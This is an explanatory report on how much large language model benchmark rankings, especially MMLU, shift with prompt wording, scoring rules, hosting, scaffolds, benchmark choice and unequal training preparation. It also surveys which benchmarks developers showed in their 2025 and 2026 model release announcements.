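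*Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the average ranking was stable across 100 versions of the prompt. The choice of subjects affected the ranking more than the prompt's wording did.

However, when Verma gave Qwen3-8B the same five MMLU examples in five different orders, its score ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%. Alzahrani and colleagues saw far less variation when they replaced the examples altogether. Verma tested only one model this way and didn't find the cause, so the result is a reason to check the order of examples, but not evidence that it usually matters this much.

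Changing the scoring rule affected the rankings more than changing the wording did. In one version of the *Check The Scoreboard* test, models could decline to answer and lost a third of a point for each wrong answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 15th to 24th on MMLU, while Llama 3.1 405B rose from 28th to 19th. This rule rewards models for declining to answer when they are likely to be wrong, which ordinary MMLU scoring does not.

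### Why testers still get different scores

Epoch AI, which runs many benchmarks itself, says testers usually write their own version of even a simple test. Four public programs for running GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, each word the prompt differently. Their default temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, ranges from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI varied both settings for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, its average score ranged from 74% to 80%. The test has only 198 questions, so chance could produce a difference that large. Developers' own scores on this benchmark also match those of independent testers.

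Scores also depend on which company hosts the model. Outsiders often test large open-weight models through hosting companies because they lack the hardware to run them. Epoch AI ran several such models on GPQA Diamond through different hosts, and each model's score varied by host. Some hosts returned empty or incomplete answers, and others returned error messages, which counted as wrong answers. One host didn't receive the setting for how much gpt-oss should reason, so the model performed equally well at all three reasoning levels. Hosts were noticeably worse at running the newer GLM-4.6 than the established Qwen3, so early tests can underrate a new model.

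The gaps can be even larger on tests where a model works as an agent, using tools over many steps. Here the score also depends on the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and passes its commands to the computer. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering test, with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own product. MMLU needs no scaffold, so this problem doesn't affect its scores.

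### What cancels out

Changing the test protocol has one effect on scores that all models share and another that differs from model to model. Using the same protocol for every model removes the shared effect from comparisons, but not the model-specific effect.

Moving from immediate answers to Google's voting method raised Gemini Ultra's MMLU score by 6.0 points and GPT-4's by 3.1. Equal gains would have left the gap between the models unchanged, but Gemini Ultra gained 2.9 points more, which turned GPT-4's lead of 0.2 points into a deficit of 2.7.

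In Alzahrani and colleagues' study, adding five worked examples to the prompt raised the scores of all 11 models, by 0.4 to 4.1 points, and changed the order of only two pairs. But the base models all gained more than the chat models. Comparing one model's five-shot score with another's zero-shot score would give the five-shot model an advantage of about 2 points on average.

The effect of wording differs somewhat between models, but testers can reduce it by averaging over several versions of the prompt, just as they can reduce the role of luck by asking more questions. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) explains that neither step reduces the effect of the scoring method or the temperature. If a tester scores a model by the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers, asking ten times as many questions won't show how it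 would have scored with written answers. The paper recommends averaging over different scoring methods and temperatures, or reporting how much the results depend on them.

Written reasoning, voting and the method of extracting answers need the most care because they can help or harm one model much more than another. Testers who use the same protocol for every model still have to choose which one. Epoch AI suggests using a standard scaffold to compare models as agents, and the best available product to find out what they can do. Similarly, on MMLU, a buyer who needs quick answers should look for scores obtained without long reasoning.

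Readers often can't make this choice because published comparisons mix protocols. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models. Only eight re-ran the rival models under a single protocol, and 22 copied some or all of the rivals' scores from other reports.

Two projects try to make such differences visible. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) provides a shared format for recording the settings behind each score. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a system that flags a model's results when two testers' scores differ by more than 5% of the scale, or 5 points on MMLU. That threshold would catch the worst failures, but it would not have flagged any of the 25 differences between HELM's scores and the developers'. Those differences were enough to move Claude 2.1 from 6th to 11th.

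## How much do rankings change when another benchmark is used?

Two benchmarks can agree well overall and still rank many pairs of models differently. When models vary widely in strength, switching from MMLU to another broad test has typically reversed the order of about one pair in nine. Switching can reverse a third or more of the pairs among a few leading models, and it often changes which of them comes first.

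### From a correlation to a share of reversed pairs

A correlation coefficient doesn't directly show how often two tests disagree about which of two models is better. If scores on both tests follow a bell curve and have a Pearson correlation of *r*, the chance that the tests put two randomly chosen models in the same order is

1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π.

The formula comes from geometry. Let *x* be the gap between the two models on the first test and *y* the gap on the second, both in standardized units. Both tests rank the models in the same order if *x* and *y* have the same sign. Because the gaps correlate at *r*, we can write *y* = *rx* + √(1 − *r*²)*z*, where *z* follows the same bell curve as *x* but is independent of it.

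We can plot *x* and *z* as a point on a plane, and the point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the center. One line through the center separates positive from negative values of *x*, another does the same for *y*, and the angle between the lines is arccos(*r*). The tests rank a pair of models in opposite orders when the point falls in either of the two wedges where *x* and *y* have different signs. Together, these wedges take up arccos(*r*)/180° of the plane. At a correlation of 0.5, the angle is 60°, so the tests rank a third of all pairs in opposite orders. At 0.9, the angle is about 26° and the share falls to 14%.

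For a Spearman correlation ρ, the matching Pearson correlation is 2 sin(πρ/6). Kendall's τ needs no conversion and no bell curve, because the share of reversed pairs is simply (1 − τ)/2. The table applies these formulas to 20 models, which form 190 pairs:

| Spearman's ρ | Kendall's τ | Pairs reversed | Reversals among 20 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.35 | 33% | 62 |
| 0.73 | 0.54 | 23% | 44 |
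| 0.90 | 0.72 | 14% | 26 |
| 0.95 | 0.81 | 10% | 18 |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 4% | 8 |

The second row shows Epoch AI's median correlation between two benchmarks. Even with a correlation of 0.90, which most people would call very high, the order of 26 pairs of models depends on the choice of benchmark.

### Where the reversals fall

Reversals are much more common among models of similar strength. Suppose two models are half a standard deviation apart on the first test, and the tests have a rank correlation of 0.90 (a Pearson correlation of about 0.91). On the second test, we would expect a gap of 0.91 × 0.5 ≈ 0.45 standard deviations. But the actual gap varies around this figure with a standard deviation of √(2(1 − 0.91²)) ≈ 0.59, so it falls below zero, which reverses the order, about 22% of the time. Here is the same calculation for other gaps:

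| Gap on the first test, in standard deviations | Chance of reversal if ρ = 0.73 | Chance of reversal if ρ = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47% | 44% |
| 0.25 | 42% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 22% |
| 1 | 21% | 6% |
| 2 | 6% | 0.1% |

When two models score very close together on one benchmark, a second benchmark reverses their order almost half the time, and a higher correlation between the benchmarks barely lowers that rate. Pairs within half a standard deviation of each other, which matter most to buyers, make up only about 28% of random pairs but produce about 70% of the reversals at a rank correlation of 0.90.

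### MMLU and other tests in 2024

*Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024) compared rankings from more than 40 benchmarks, using results up to January 2024. Its main comparison covers seven broad tests, with 20 randomly chosen models for each pair of tests. Kendall's τ between MMLU and the other six ranged from 0.75 to 0.81, so switching from MMLU to any of them reversed the order of 10% to 12% of the pairs of models. MMLU had the highest average τ with the other tests, at 0.78, while the lowest average was 0.65. This made MMLU a sensible choice for someone who wanted a single score in early 2024.

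One of the six was Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), which ranks models by people's votes. Its τ with MMLU was 0.76. Agreement was much lower among the leading models. Laskar, Alqahtani and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Survey and Critical Review on Evaluating Large Language Models*, compared the Arena with two versions of MMLU, one run by Stanford's HELM project and one published by the company Vellum. All six models in their comparison were in the Arena's top ten. The table shows their order relative to one another:

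| Model | Chatbot Arena | MMLU (HELM) | MMLU (Vellum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-4 (January 2024 preview) | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 6 | 6 | 5 |

The six models form 15 pairs. HELM's MMLU ranking orders five of them differently from the Arena (τ = 0.33), and Vellum's orders six differently (τ = 0.20). Claude 3 Opus was first on HELM's MMLU but fifth in the Arena. The two MMLU rankings disagree with each other on three pairs, so some of the difference from the Arena probably comes from how testers ran MMLU, as well as from what it measures.

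Even two tests of the same skill can rank models differently. Laskar and colleagues point out that Alibaba's Qwen2 beat Meta's Llama 3 on most benchmarks, including the programming test HumanEval, but lost to it on MBPP, another programming test.

Very different tests can rank models similarly when the models vary widely. In *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang (2024) asked 29 models whether simple arguments with words such as "if" and "might" were valid. Accuracy on these questions correlated highly with MMLU and GSM8K scores and with Arena ratings.

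In the few results that allow a direct comparison with MMLU, MMLU-Pro mostly changed the distances between models. When both models answered immediately, GPT-4o led GPT-4 Turbo by 0.5 points on MMLU and 5.1 on MMLU-Pro. The five models in Wang and colleagues' experiments with written reasoning ranked in the same order on both tests. Only two pairs of these models had close scores, so the unchanged order is weak evidence of how often MMLU-Pro would reverse close competitors.

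### Rankings of newer models

More recent comparisons rarely include MMLU, but they show how much the order of current models depends on the test. In *Language Equality has a Price* (Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues, 2026), models play 14 dialogue games. In one, a player describes a word without using certain related words, and in another, two players negotiate how to divide a set of items. Two copies of the same model usually play together, and a program checks whether they follow the rules and reach the goal.

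One study compared the English ranking of five models with their rankings on four other benchmarks. Two of the models were commercial (Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4) and three were open-weight (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.2 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra).

| Compared with the dialogue games | Kendall's τ | Pairs reversed, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena (human votes) | 0.60 | 2 |
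| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.40 | 3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 0.20 | 4 |
| BrowseComp (finding information on the web) | 0.00 | 5 |

Agreement seems to fall as the tests become less like conversation, and Hakimov and colleagues suggest that the games measure something the other benchmarks miss. But τ falls from 0.60 to 0.00 if just three more pairs of models are ranked in the opposite order, and a random ordering of five models would give a τ of 0.60 or higher about 12% of the time. The scores on the other benchmarks also came from the models' developers, who used different protocols.

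Much of the disagreement comes from Nemotron-3-Ultra, which was third in the games but 91st on LMArena. If GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro both ranked above it on LMArena, the two rankings differ only in where they place Nemotron, with the other four models in the same order on both. Nemotron reliably followed the rules of the games, but people didn't much like its answers in open conversation.

Changing only the language of the games also changed the ranking. The full study covered nine models in 30 languages. Nemotron ranked third in English, fifth on average and seventh in Maltese. Six of the 36 pairs of models changed order between English and Maltese, although GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 were first and second in both. An English benchmark could therefore mislead a company with customers in Malta, even if it tested the right skill.

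Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, provides results for stronger models. The table below combines figures from its September 2026 announcements on GPT-6 Astra and on versions 4.2 and 4.3 of its Intelligence Index, which averages scores from several tests (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The table covers OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5, but not every announcement lists all four models.

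| Test | Task | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete technical work from a computer's command line | Astra 59.1%, Fable 5.1 52.0%, Opus 5 49.0%, Sol 39.9% |
| GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long professional documents | Astra 33.2%, Sol 28.2%, Fable 5.1 26.2% |
| AA-Briefcase | Carry out office projects that would last several weeks | Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, then Astra, then Sol |
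| SciCode | Write scientific programs | Fable 5.1 ahead of Astra |
| DeepSWE | Solve software engineering problems | Sol 72%, Astra 68% |
| GDPval-AA v2 | Do tasks from 44 occupations | Sol about 45 rating points ahead of Astra |
| Intelligence Index v4.3 | Weighted average of 11 measures | Astra and Fable 5.1 53, Opus 5 51, Sol 47 |

Astra and Fable 5.1 tie on the overall index, but each leads on some of the tests. Sol is last of the four on the index and on Terminal-Bench, yet it beats Fable 5.1 on GDP.pdf and beats its successor, Astra, on two tests of practical work. On the usual rating scale, a 45-point lead means winning about 56% of head-to-head comparisons. Artificial Analysis found that Astra took only 24 turns per task on GDPval-AA, compared with 45 for Sol and 60 for Fable 5.1, so Astra may have stopped too soon.

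Chance could explain some of these differences. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has only 66 tasks, so a score near 55% could have a standard error of up to 6 points. Astra's 19-point lead over Sol is probably real, but its 7-point lead over Fable 5.1 is less certain. Artificial Analysis reported GDP.pdf scores of 33.2% for Astra and 28.2% for Sol on September 4, but 31% and 27% five days later. These changes are about as large as Sol's 2-point lead over Fable 5.1 on that test.

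### Replacing the tests in an index

Artificial Analysis has replaced many of the tests in its Intelligence Index, and each replacement shows how much a ranking depends on the tests it uses. Version 3.0 included MMLU-Pro. AIgazine's *AI model index shows Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 leading* reports that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 tied for first on that version with 73 points, ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 with 70.

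In January 2026, version 4.0 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index dropped MMLU-Pro, the mathematics test AIME 2025 and the coding test LiveCodeBench. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reports that AI companies had long cited all three in their marketing. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.2 led the new version with 51 points, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 49 and Gemini 3 Pro with 48. Gemini 3 Pro fell from a tie for first place to third, although the model had not changed.

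GPT-6 Astra's ranking also changed within weeks of its release. OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reports that Artificial Analysis first found Astra performed about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on its index. Version 4.2 of the index added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf and removed GPQA Diamond because it was saturated. On that version, Astra led Sol by 4 points but was behind Fable 5.1. Version 4.3 replaced two tests that together count for only 15% of the index, and Astra then led Sol by 6 points and tied with Fable 5.1.

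Terminal-Bench 4.0, one of the new tests, makes up 10% of the index, so Astra's 7.1-point lead over Fable 5.1 on that test amounts to 0.7 points overall. At the top of the index, that is enough to make the difference between a tie and second place. Artificial Analysis also corrected answer keys and improved its grading for version 4.2, so the choice of tests doesn't explain all of the movement.

### Which models and which benchmarks

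Perlitz and colleagues show that the measured agreement between two benchmarks depends heavily on how researchers calculate it. People who build a new benchmark often check it by correlating its scores with those from an established one, but there is no standard way to do this. A few choices in the calculation can therefore make the same benchmark appear valid or invalid.

How well a benchmark appears to agree with established ones depends on which established benchmark it is compared with. AlpacaEval 2, which tests how well models follow instructions, had a rank correlation (τ) of 0.82 with Chatbot Arena but only 0.57 with MT-Bench, a test of conversation, although researchers generally think that the Arena and MT-Bench measure similar abilities. A developer validating AlpacaEval 2 could therefore report either strong or mediocre agreement, depending on which of the two they used.

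The choice of models matters at least as much. The τ between Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99, depending on how many models the researchers included. Agreement was also lower among models ranked next to each other than among the same number of models chosen at random, as we would expect from the calculation above. Perlitz and colleagues report that benchmarks almost never agree on the top three models.

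In their own comparison of the seven tests, MMLU had a τ of 0.76 with Chatbot Arena and 0.81 with the Hugging Face leaderboard, an average of six tests that include MMLU. Yet the leaderboard and the Arena had a τ of only 0.36, which would be impossible if all three figures came from the same models, with no ties. In that case, MMLU would order 12% of model pairs differently from the Arena and 9.5% differently from the leaderboard. The Arena and the leaderboard can order a pair differently only if MMLU's order differs from one of theirs, so they would differ on at most 21.5% of pairs, and their τ would be at least 0.57. The figure of 0.36 must therefore depend partly on which models were in each sample.

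Researchers also use different correlation coefficients and different cutoffs for "high" agreement. In the data that Perlitz and colleagues collected, a Kendall's τ of 0.70 typically went with a Pearson correlation of about 0.81. With a cutoff of 0.8, two such benchmarks would agree by Pearson correlation but not by τ.

Perlitz and colleagues released a software package, BenchBench, to make such comparisons more consistent. It compares a benchmark's ranking with the combined ranking from many others. They recommend using at least ten randomly chosen models and also reporting agreement separately for small groups of models ranked close together, which is the figure a buyer needs. Together, these recommendations cut the standard deviation of the results from 0.31 to 0.10.

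BenchBench also replaces fixed cutoffs with a relative one. A benchmark passes if its agreement with the combined ranking is no more than one standard deviation below the average for other benchmarks. This cutoff accounts for which models are compared, but most benchmarks will pass even if all of them agree poorly with the combined ranking. A pass therefore shows that a benchmark is typical of its kind, not that it measures the right thing.

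Two benchmarks can rank models differently because they measure different abilities or because one of them is too noisy to rank close models consistently, and a correlation can't show which is the cause. High agreement doesn't prove that two benchmarks require the same abilities. *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks Through Perplexity in the Wild* examined 32 models on 89 benchmarks and found uniformly high correlations between scores, even though other evidence suggested that the benchmarks required different abilities.

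### Unequal preparation

Rankings may also change because developers prepare their models better for some tests than for others. Suppose that, if fully prepared, model A would score 78% on each of two tests and model B would score 74%. B is fully prepared for the first test and scores 74%, but it is poorly prepared for the second and loses 8 points, scoring 66%. Incomplete preparation lowers A's score by 6 points on the first test and 2 on the second, to 72% and 76%. B therefore ranks higher on the first test and A on the second. These scores might suggest that the models have different strengths, although A would score higher on both tests if both models were fully prepared.

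*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) calls such preparation "training on the test task". It differs from contamination because the model doesn't have to see any of the test's questions. A developer might include thousands of other exam questions in the training data. This is a legitimate way to build a better model, but it makes comparisons harder, since one model may look better than another only because it was trained more on that kind of task.

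Preparation for the test seems to have affected MMLU scores. Newer models scored higher than older models of the same scale. According to a summary from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, after the researchers adjusted for preparation, accuracy rose with scale in the same way for old and new models. If so, some of the apparent progress on MMLU came from better preparation for tests like it.

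In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested whether giving models equal practice would also make different benchmarks rank them more similarly. They evaluated 61 open-weight models from six families, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters, on 24 benchmarks. The benchmarks did not include MMLU, but most were multiple-choice tests on subjects such as medicine, mathematics and everyday reasoning. Each had at least 1,000 training questions separate from the test questions.

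The team first ranked the models without additional training. Then, for each benchmark, they gave a fresh copy of every original model the same training on the benchmark's practice questions and tested it on that benchmark. This produced 1,464 trained models. They tried three training speeds for each and kept the version that did best on a separate set of questions, so that a poor choice of speed wouldn't lower any model's score.

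Equal practice raised the average τ between two benchmarks from 0.52 to 0.76, which cut the share of model pairs ranked in opposite orders from 24% to 12%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. NQ-Open, a test of factual questions without answer options, had one of the largest gains, with its average τ with the other benchmarks rising from 0.23 to 0.74. The τ between the two mathematics benchmarks rose from 0.55 to 0.84, so much of their earlier disagreement probably did not reflect differences in mathematical ability.

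Equal practice also made the models' results more consistent with a single general factor. The first principal component's share of the variance rose from 70% to 86%, and from 74% to 93% among the Qwen models alone. The smaller components that other researchers have interpreted as separate skills may therefore partly reflect what each developer trained its models to do.

### Is the agreement real?

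The extra training seems to have revealed differences that already existed between the models, rather than creating this agreement artificially, for instance by making the models more alike. Zhang and colleagues tested this by measuring, before the extra training, how well each model predicted new text from Wikipedia, the question site StackExchange and a collection of scientific papers, all written in 2025, after the models' release. For base models, the ranking on this measure had an average τ of 0.78 with the benchmark rankings after the extra training. For models that developers had already tuned to follow instructions, the average was only 0.51, but such tuning makes models worse at predicting ordinary text, so the measure is less informative for them.

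Part of the improvement may have other explanations. Zhang and colleagues tested the models without worked examples, and the training taught them the format of each test as well as its content. Some models may have ranked low at first because they didn't answer in the expected way, and a few examples in the prompt might also have reduced that problem. The team also left out six benchmarks on which training gave odd results, such as those where more than a fifth of the models failed to improve, which made the remaining set more favorable to the method.

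The resulting ranking may also largely reflect scale. The largest model had 200 times as many parameters as the smallest, and the first component rose with the computation used in the original training. This wide range of sizes could explain why τ reached 0.76, and τ would probably be lower among models of similar size. The range can't explain why τ rose, because both comparisons used the same models.

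### Which ranking is the true one?

Zhang and colleagues say that testing models after equal practice measures their *potential*, meaning how well they can do after adaptation to a task, while ordinary testing measures how well they work as released. The two rankings can differ and both be correct. So even if unequal preparation causes much of the disagreement between benchmarks, the ranking after equal practice is not necessarily the true one.

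If one company trained its model on thousands of tax questions and a rival didn't, the first company's model, as released, is more useful to an accountant, even if the rival's model could have learned the subject better with the same training. Such preparation makes a benchmark score misleading only when it helps on the test but not in actual use. For example, practice at choosing among four options may raise a model's MMLU score without improving its answers to an accountant's open questions.

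A company that plans to train an open-weight model on its own data should care more about potential. Zhang and colleagues found that rankings of potential were fairly similar even across benchmarks on unrelated subjects. For example, the average τ between mathematics and medicine benchmarks rose from 0.59 to 0.77 when all the models received the same training before each test. Such a company could therefore learn a good deal from a few benchmarks, as long as it gave all the candidates the same training first.

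Giving every model equal practice before a test could also change developers' incentives. *Leaderboard Incentives* (2026) models the competition between developers as a game and proves that current benchmarks have no Nash equilibrium, because some developer can always gain by changing how it alone prepares for the test. If testers tune every model before testing it, the game has exactly one equilibrium under mild conditions, and it ranks the models by their underlying quality.

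The main practical obstacle is that many newer benchmarks don't come with training questions. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a version of the method that uses reinforcement learning and needs no separate training data. This version also brought the rankings on two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MathQA, closer together. But some companies make it difficult for outsiders to train their models at all, so independent testers can't easily find out whether the rankings of models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 would also become more similar across benchmarks.

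## Which benchmarks do developers show when they release a model?

Developers of leading models have mostly stopped showing MMLU when they announce a release. In 2025 it was still among the ten most popular benchmarks in release announcements, mainly because of open models. By late 2026 it was missing from the main results tables of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. No single test has replaced it. Most benchmarks appear in only one developer's announcements, so a buyer can compare rival models directly on only a few tests.

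### The announcements of 2025

Baack and colleagues collected the benchmarks that 11 developers mentioned when they released models in 2025. They chose developers whose models did well on Chatbot Arena and were listed as notable in Stanford's yearly AI Index report. Seven are American or European (the Allen Institute for AI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI) and four are Chinese (Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Z.ai).

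The team read each press release or company blog post and recorded its benchmarks by hand. They left out research papers, technical documentation and model cards, which describe a model's testing and risks in more detail, because they wanted to study what developers tell the general public. Developers may therefore have reported benchmarks elsewhere that are missing from the data. The team also merged different names for the same test. They found 231 benchmarks across 139 releases, though 27 of the releases mentioned none.

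Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. The most common, the mathematics competition AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of releases, the tenth most common in 24.5%, and the fifteenth in 16.0%. These percentages fit a total of 94 releases (AIME 2025 would have appeared in 44) better than 139, probably because the team counted different sizes of a model as one release and excluded announcements without benchmarks.

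The 63.2% figure somewhat overstates how hard it is to compare two ordinary chatbots. The 139 releases include models that generate images, audio or video, which need their own tests. In addition, more than a quarter of the benchmarks were published in 2025, so other developers had little time to adopt them. But even the most popular benchmark was missing from more than half of the releases.

### How the team measured popularity

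A simple count of releases would favor the tests preferred by developers that release many models. Baack and colleagues therefore also counted how many developers used each test, and combined the two numbers with a geometric mean:

popularity = √(number of developers × number of releases).

Suppose only one developer shows test A, in 25 releases, while five developers show test B in a total of 10 releases. Test A scores √(1 × 25) = 5 and test B scores √(5 × 10) ≈ 7.1, so B ranks higher despite appearing in fewer releases.

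By this measure, AIME 2025 came first, followed by GPQA Diamond and the coding test LiveCodeBench. MMLU came tenth, but its rank depended heavily on the type of model. The table shows each test's rank across all releases and for each type of model. Developers of "fully open-source" models typically publish the training data and code as well as the parameters.

| Benchmark | All | Closed | Open-weight | Fully open-source | Western | Chinese |
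|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 2 | 1 | 4 | none | 1 | 8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 4 | 16 | 2 | 12 | 7 | 2 |
| MMLU | 10 | 35 | 6 | 1 | 14 | 8 |
| MMMLU | 11 | 8 | 19 | none | 8 | 45 |

MMLU ranked first among the benchmarks developers showed when releasing fully open-source models, though there were only ten such releases. It ranked 35th for closed models. One likely reason for the difference is that many open models are smaller and score further below the maximum, so MMLU can still distinguish between them.

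The two groups of developers had also moved to different versions of the test. MMLU-Pro, the harder successor, was the second most frequently shown benchmark for open-weight models but 16th for closed ones. Developers of closed models more often showed MMMLU, a translation of MMLU's test questions into other languages. Translating a question doesn't correct its answer key, so MMMLU probably has many of the same errors as the original.

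### What replaced MMLU's subjects

The newer tests cover a much narrower range of academic subjects than MMLU, most of whose questions are outside STEM. GPQA Diamond covers only science, with 47% chemistry, 43% physics and 10% biology, according to Baack and colleagues. Humanity's Last Exam is 41% mathematics and only 9% humanities and social sciences combined. MMLU-Pro kept more of MMLU's breadth, with 9% law, 4% philosophy and 3% history.

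A lawyer will therefore learn less about a model's legal knowledge from a release announcement than from MMLU's subject scores. This matters less if models that are good at science also tend to be good at law, as the high correlations within MMLU suggest. But announcements no longer include the scores a reader would need to identify a model that is good at science and weak at law.

### One test under several names

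Developers disagree about what the benchmarks measure. LiveCodeBench's creators describe it as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it called it that. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes called it a test of reasoning. Alibaba listed it under "instructions", "post-training" or just "text", and xAI changed its label from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Baack and colleagues found similar inconsistencies for every benchmark.

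Some of this inconsistent labeling is harmless, since programming does require reasoning. But a reader who compares two models' "reasoning" results may be comparing a coding test with a science exam. It is harder to excuse a company for changing labels between its own releases, because readers can't tell whether the new model is better at reasoning or the company has only changed the label.

A benchmark's original label can also be misleading. Desai and colleagues examined BBQ, which is often the only test of social bias in recent commercial releases. They found that ranking models by BBQ accuracy gave results closer to those of reasoning tests than to those of other bias tests. A company could therefore improve its BBQ score by building a model that reasons better, even if the model is no less biased.

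### Tests that developers write themselves

Developers helped create 36 of the 231 benchmarks and then used them to evaluate their own models. OpenAI showed ten of these. More than half of the 36 were published in 2025, which Baack and colleagues interpret as a growing trend. Across all the benchmarks, 43.9% of authors worked in industry and 39.0% in academia. For benchmarks published in 2025, the figures were 49.3% and 33.0%. These are shares of authors, so benchmarks with more authors count for more.

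A developer that writes its own test can choose tasks that suit its model, but it may also have good reasons to write one. OpenAI's September 2026 release page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen those flaws before, so it built a private version from flaws discovered between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on that version. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5% on the public version and 5.5% on the private one. The two versions may differ in difficulty or scoring, but OpenAI's own test made its models look much weaker than the public one did.

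Outsiders usually can't check a private test. Eight of the 40 rows in OpenAI's tables are labeled internal, and 13 rows have no score from any rival company. Those 13 can show that Astra improved on earlier OpenAI models, but they don't help someone choose between Astra and Claude.

### Three release tables from late 2026

OpenAI's page can be compared with two others from November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and the page for Gemini 4 Carbon by Google DeepMind. OpenAI lists 40 results, Google 17 and Anthropic 14. Here are the benchmarks that appear in at least two of the three, together with GPQA Diamond and the versions of MMLU:

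| Benchmark | What it tests | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench | Business workflows | yes | yes | yes |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific work by an agent | yes | yes | yes |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | version 2.0 | version 2.1 | version 2.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Technical work from the command line | yes | yes | no |
| Agents' Last Exam | Computer use | yes | yes | no |
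| ExploitGym | Attacking software | yes | yes | no |
| SEC-bench Pro | Cybersecurity | yes | yes | no |
| Artificial Analysis index | Average of several tests | version 4.1.1 | version 5.0 | no |
| FrontierCode | Coding by an agent | version 1.1 | no | version 2.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions | yes | no | yes |
| FrontierSWE 2 | Software engineering | no | yes | yes |
| Chartography | Reading charts | no | yes | yes |
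| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | yes | no | no |
| MMLU, MMLU-Pro, MMMLU | Academic subjects | no | no | no |

If different versions of a test count as one, the three companies show 55 benchmarks between them. Only three appear in all three tables, and 43 appear in one. Only Anthropic shows tests of robotics and protein design. Only Google shows Vending-Bench 2, where the score is a bank balance, and GraphWalks, which tests models on very long inputs. Only OpenAI shows the three ARC-AGI tests of abstract reasoning.

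Of the 15 most popular benchmarks of 2025, only GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam appear in any of the three tables. In November 2025, Google's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* highlighted seven results, including those two tests, the image test MMMU-Pro and the model's LMArena rating. None of the seven appears in the Gemini 4 Carbon table, so readers can't use the two announcements to measure how much Google's models improved in between.

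MMLU and its variants still appear outside these tables. The August 2026 survey by Agarwal and Jain, which also covered longer technical reports, gives Claude Opus 5 a score of 91.6% on MMLU-Pro. The survey also found MMLU scores for several Indian models, and one developer, BharatGen, reports results on a Hindi version.

### The same test in different tables

Even on the shared benchmarks, the three companies sometimes give different scores for the same model. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Google lists 64.8% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 63.3% for GPT-6 Astra, so its own model is ahead. Anthropic lists the same 64.8% for Carbon but 68.1% for Astra, which reverses the order. OpenAI lists 64.6% for Astra.

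The ranking also reverses on OSWorld 2.1. Anthropic's older model, Claude Fable 5.1, beats Astra by 83.5% to 79.5% in Anthropic's table but loses by 76.8% to 80.9% in Google's. Differences in settings probably explain much of this. Google took its Terminal-Bench-Science figures from Artificial Analysis, while Anthropic says it generally shows each model at its highest available effort. On the earlier OSWorld 2.0, OpenAI says it used the official settings for Claude models instead of the modified tasks and grading that Anthropic had used.

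### Marketing or measurement?

Baack and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks in release announcements serve less as standard measurements than as "flexible narrative devices" that help companies position their products. They argue that many of the popular general tests promote a story of progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. MMLU-Pro and MMMU, a test with images, were explicitly designed to track progress toward "Expert AGI", defined as performing at or above the 90th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of tasks. A high score then suggests that a model is close to replacing skilled workers, although neither test measures how well a model would do their jobs.

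Companies sometimes link benchmark results to claims about progress toward AGI. The Next Web (2026) reported that OpenAI presented Astra as an important step toward AGI, alongside a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, compared with 7.8% for its predecessor.

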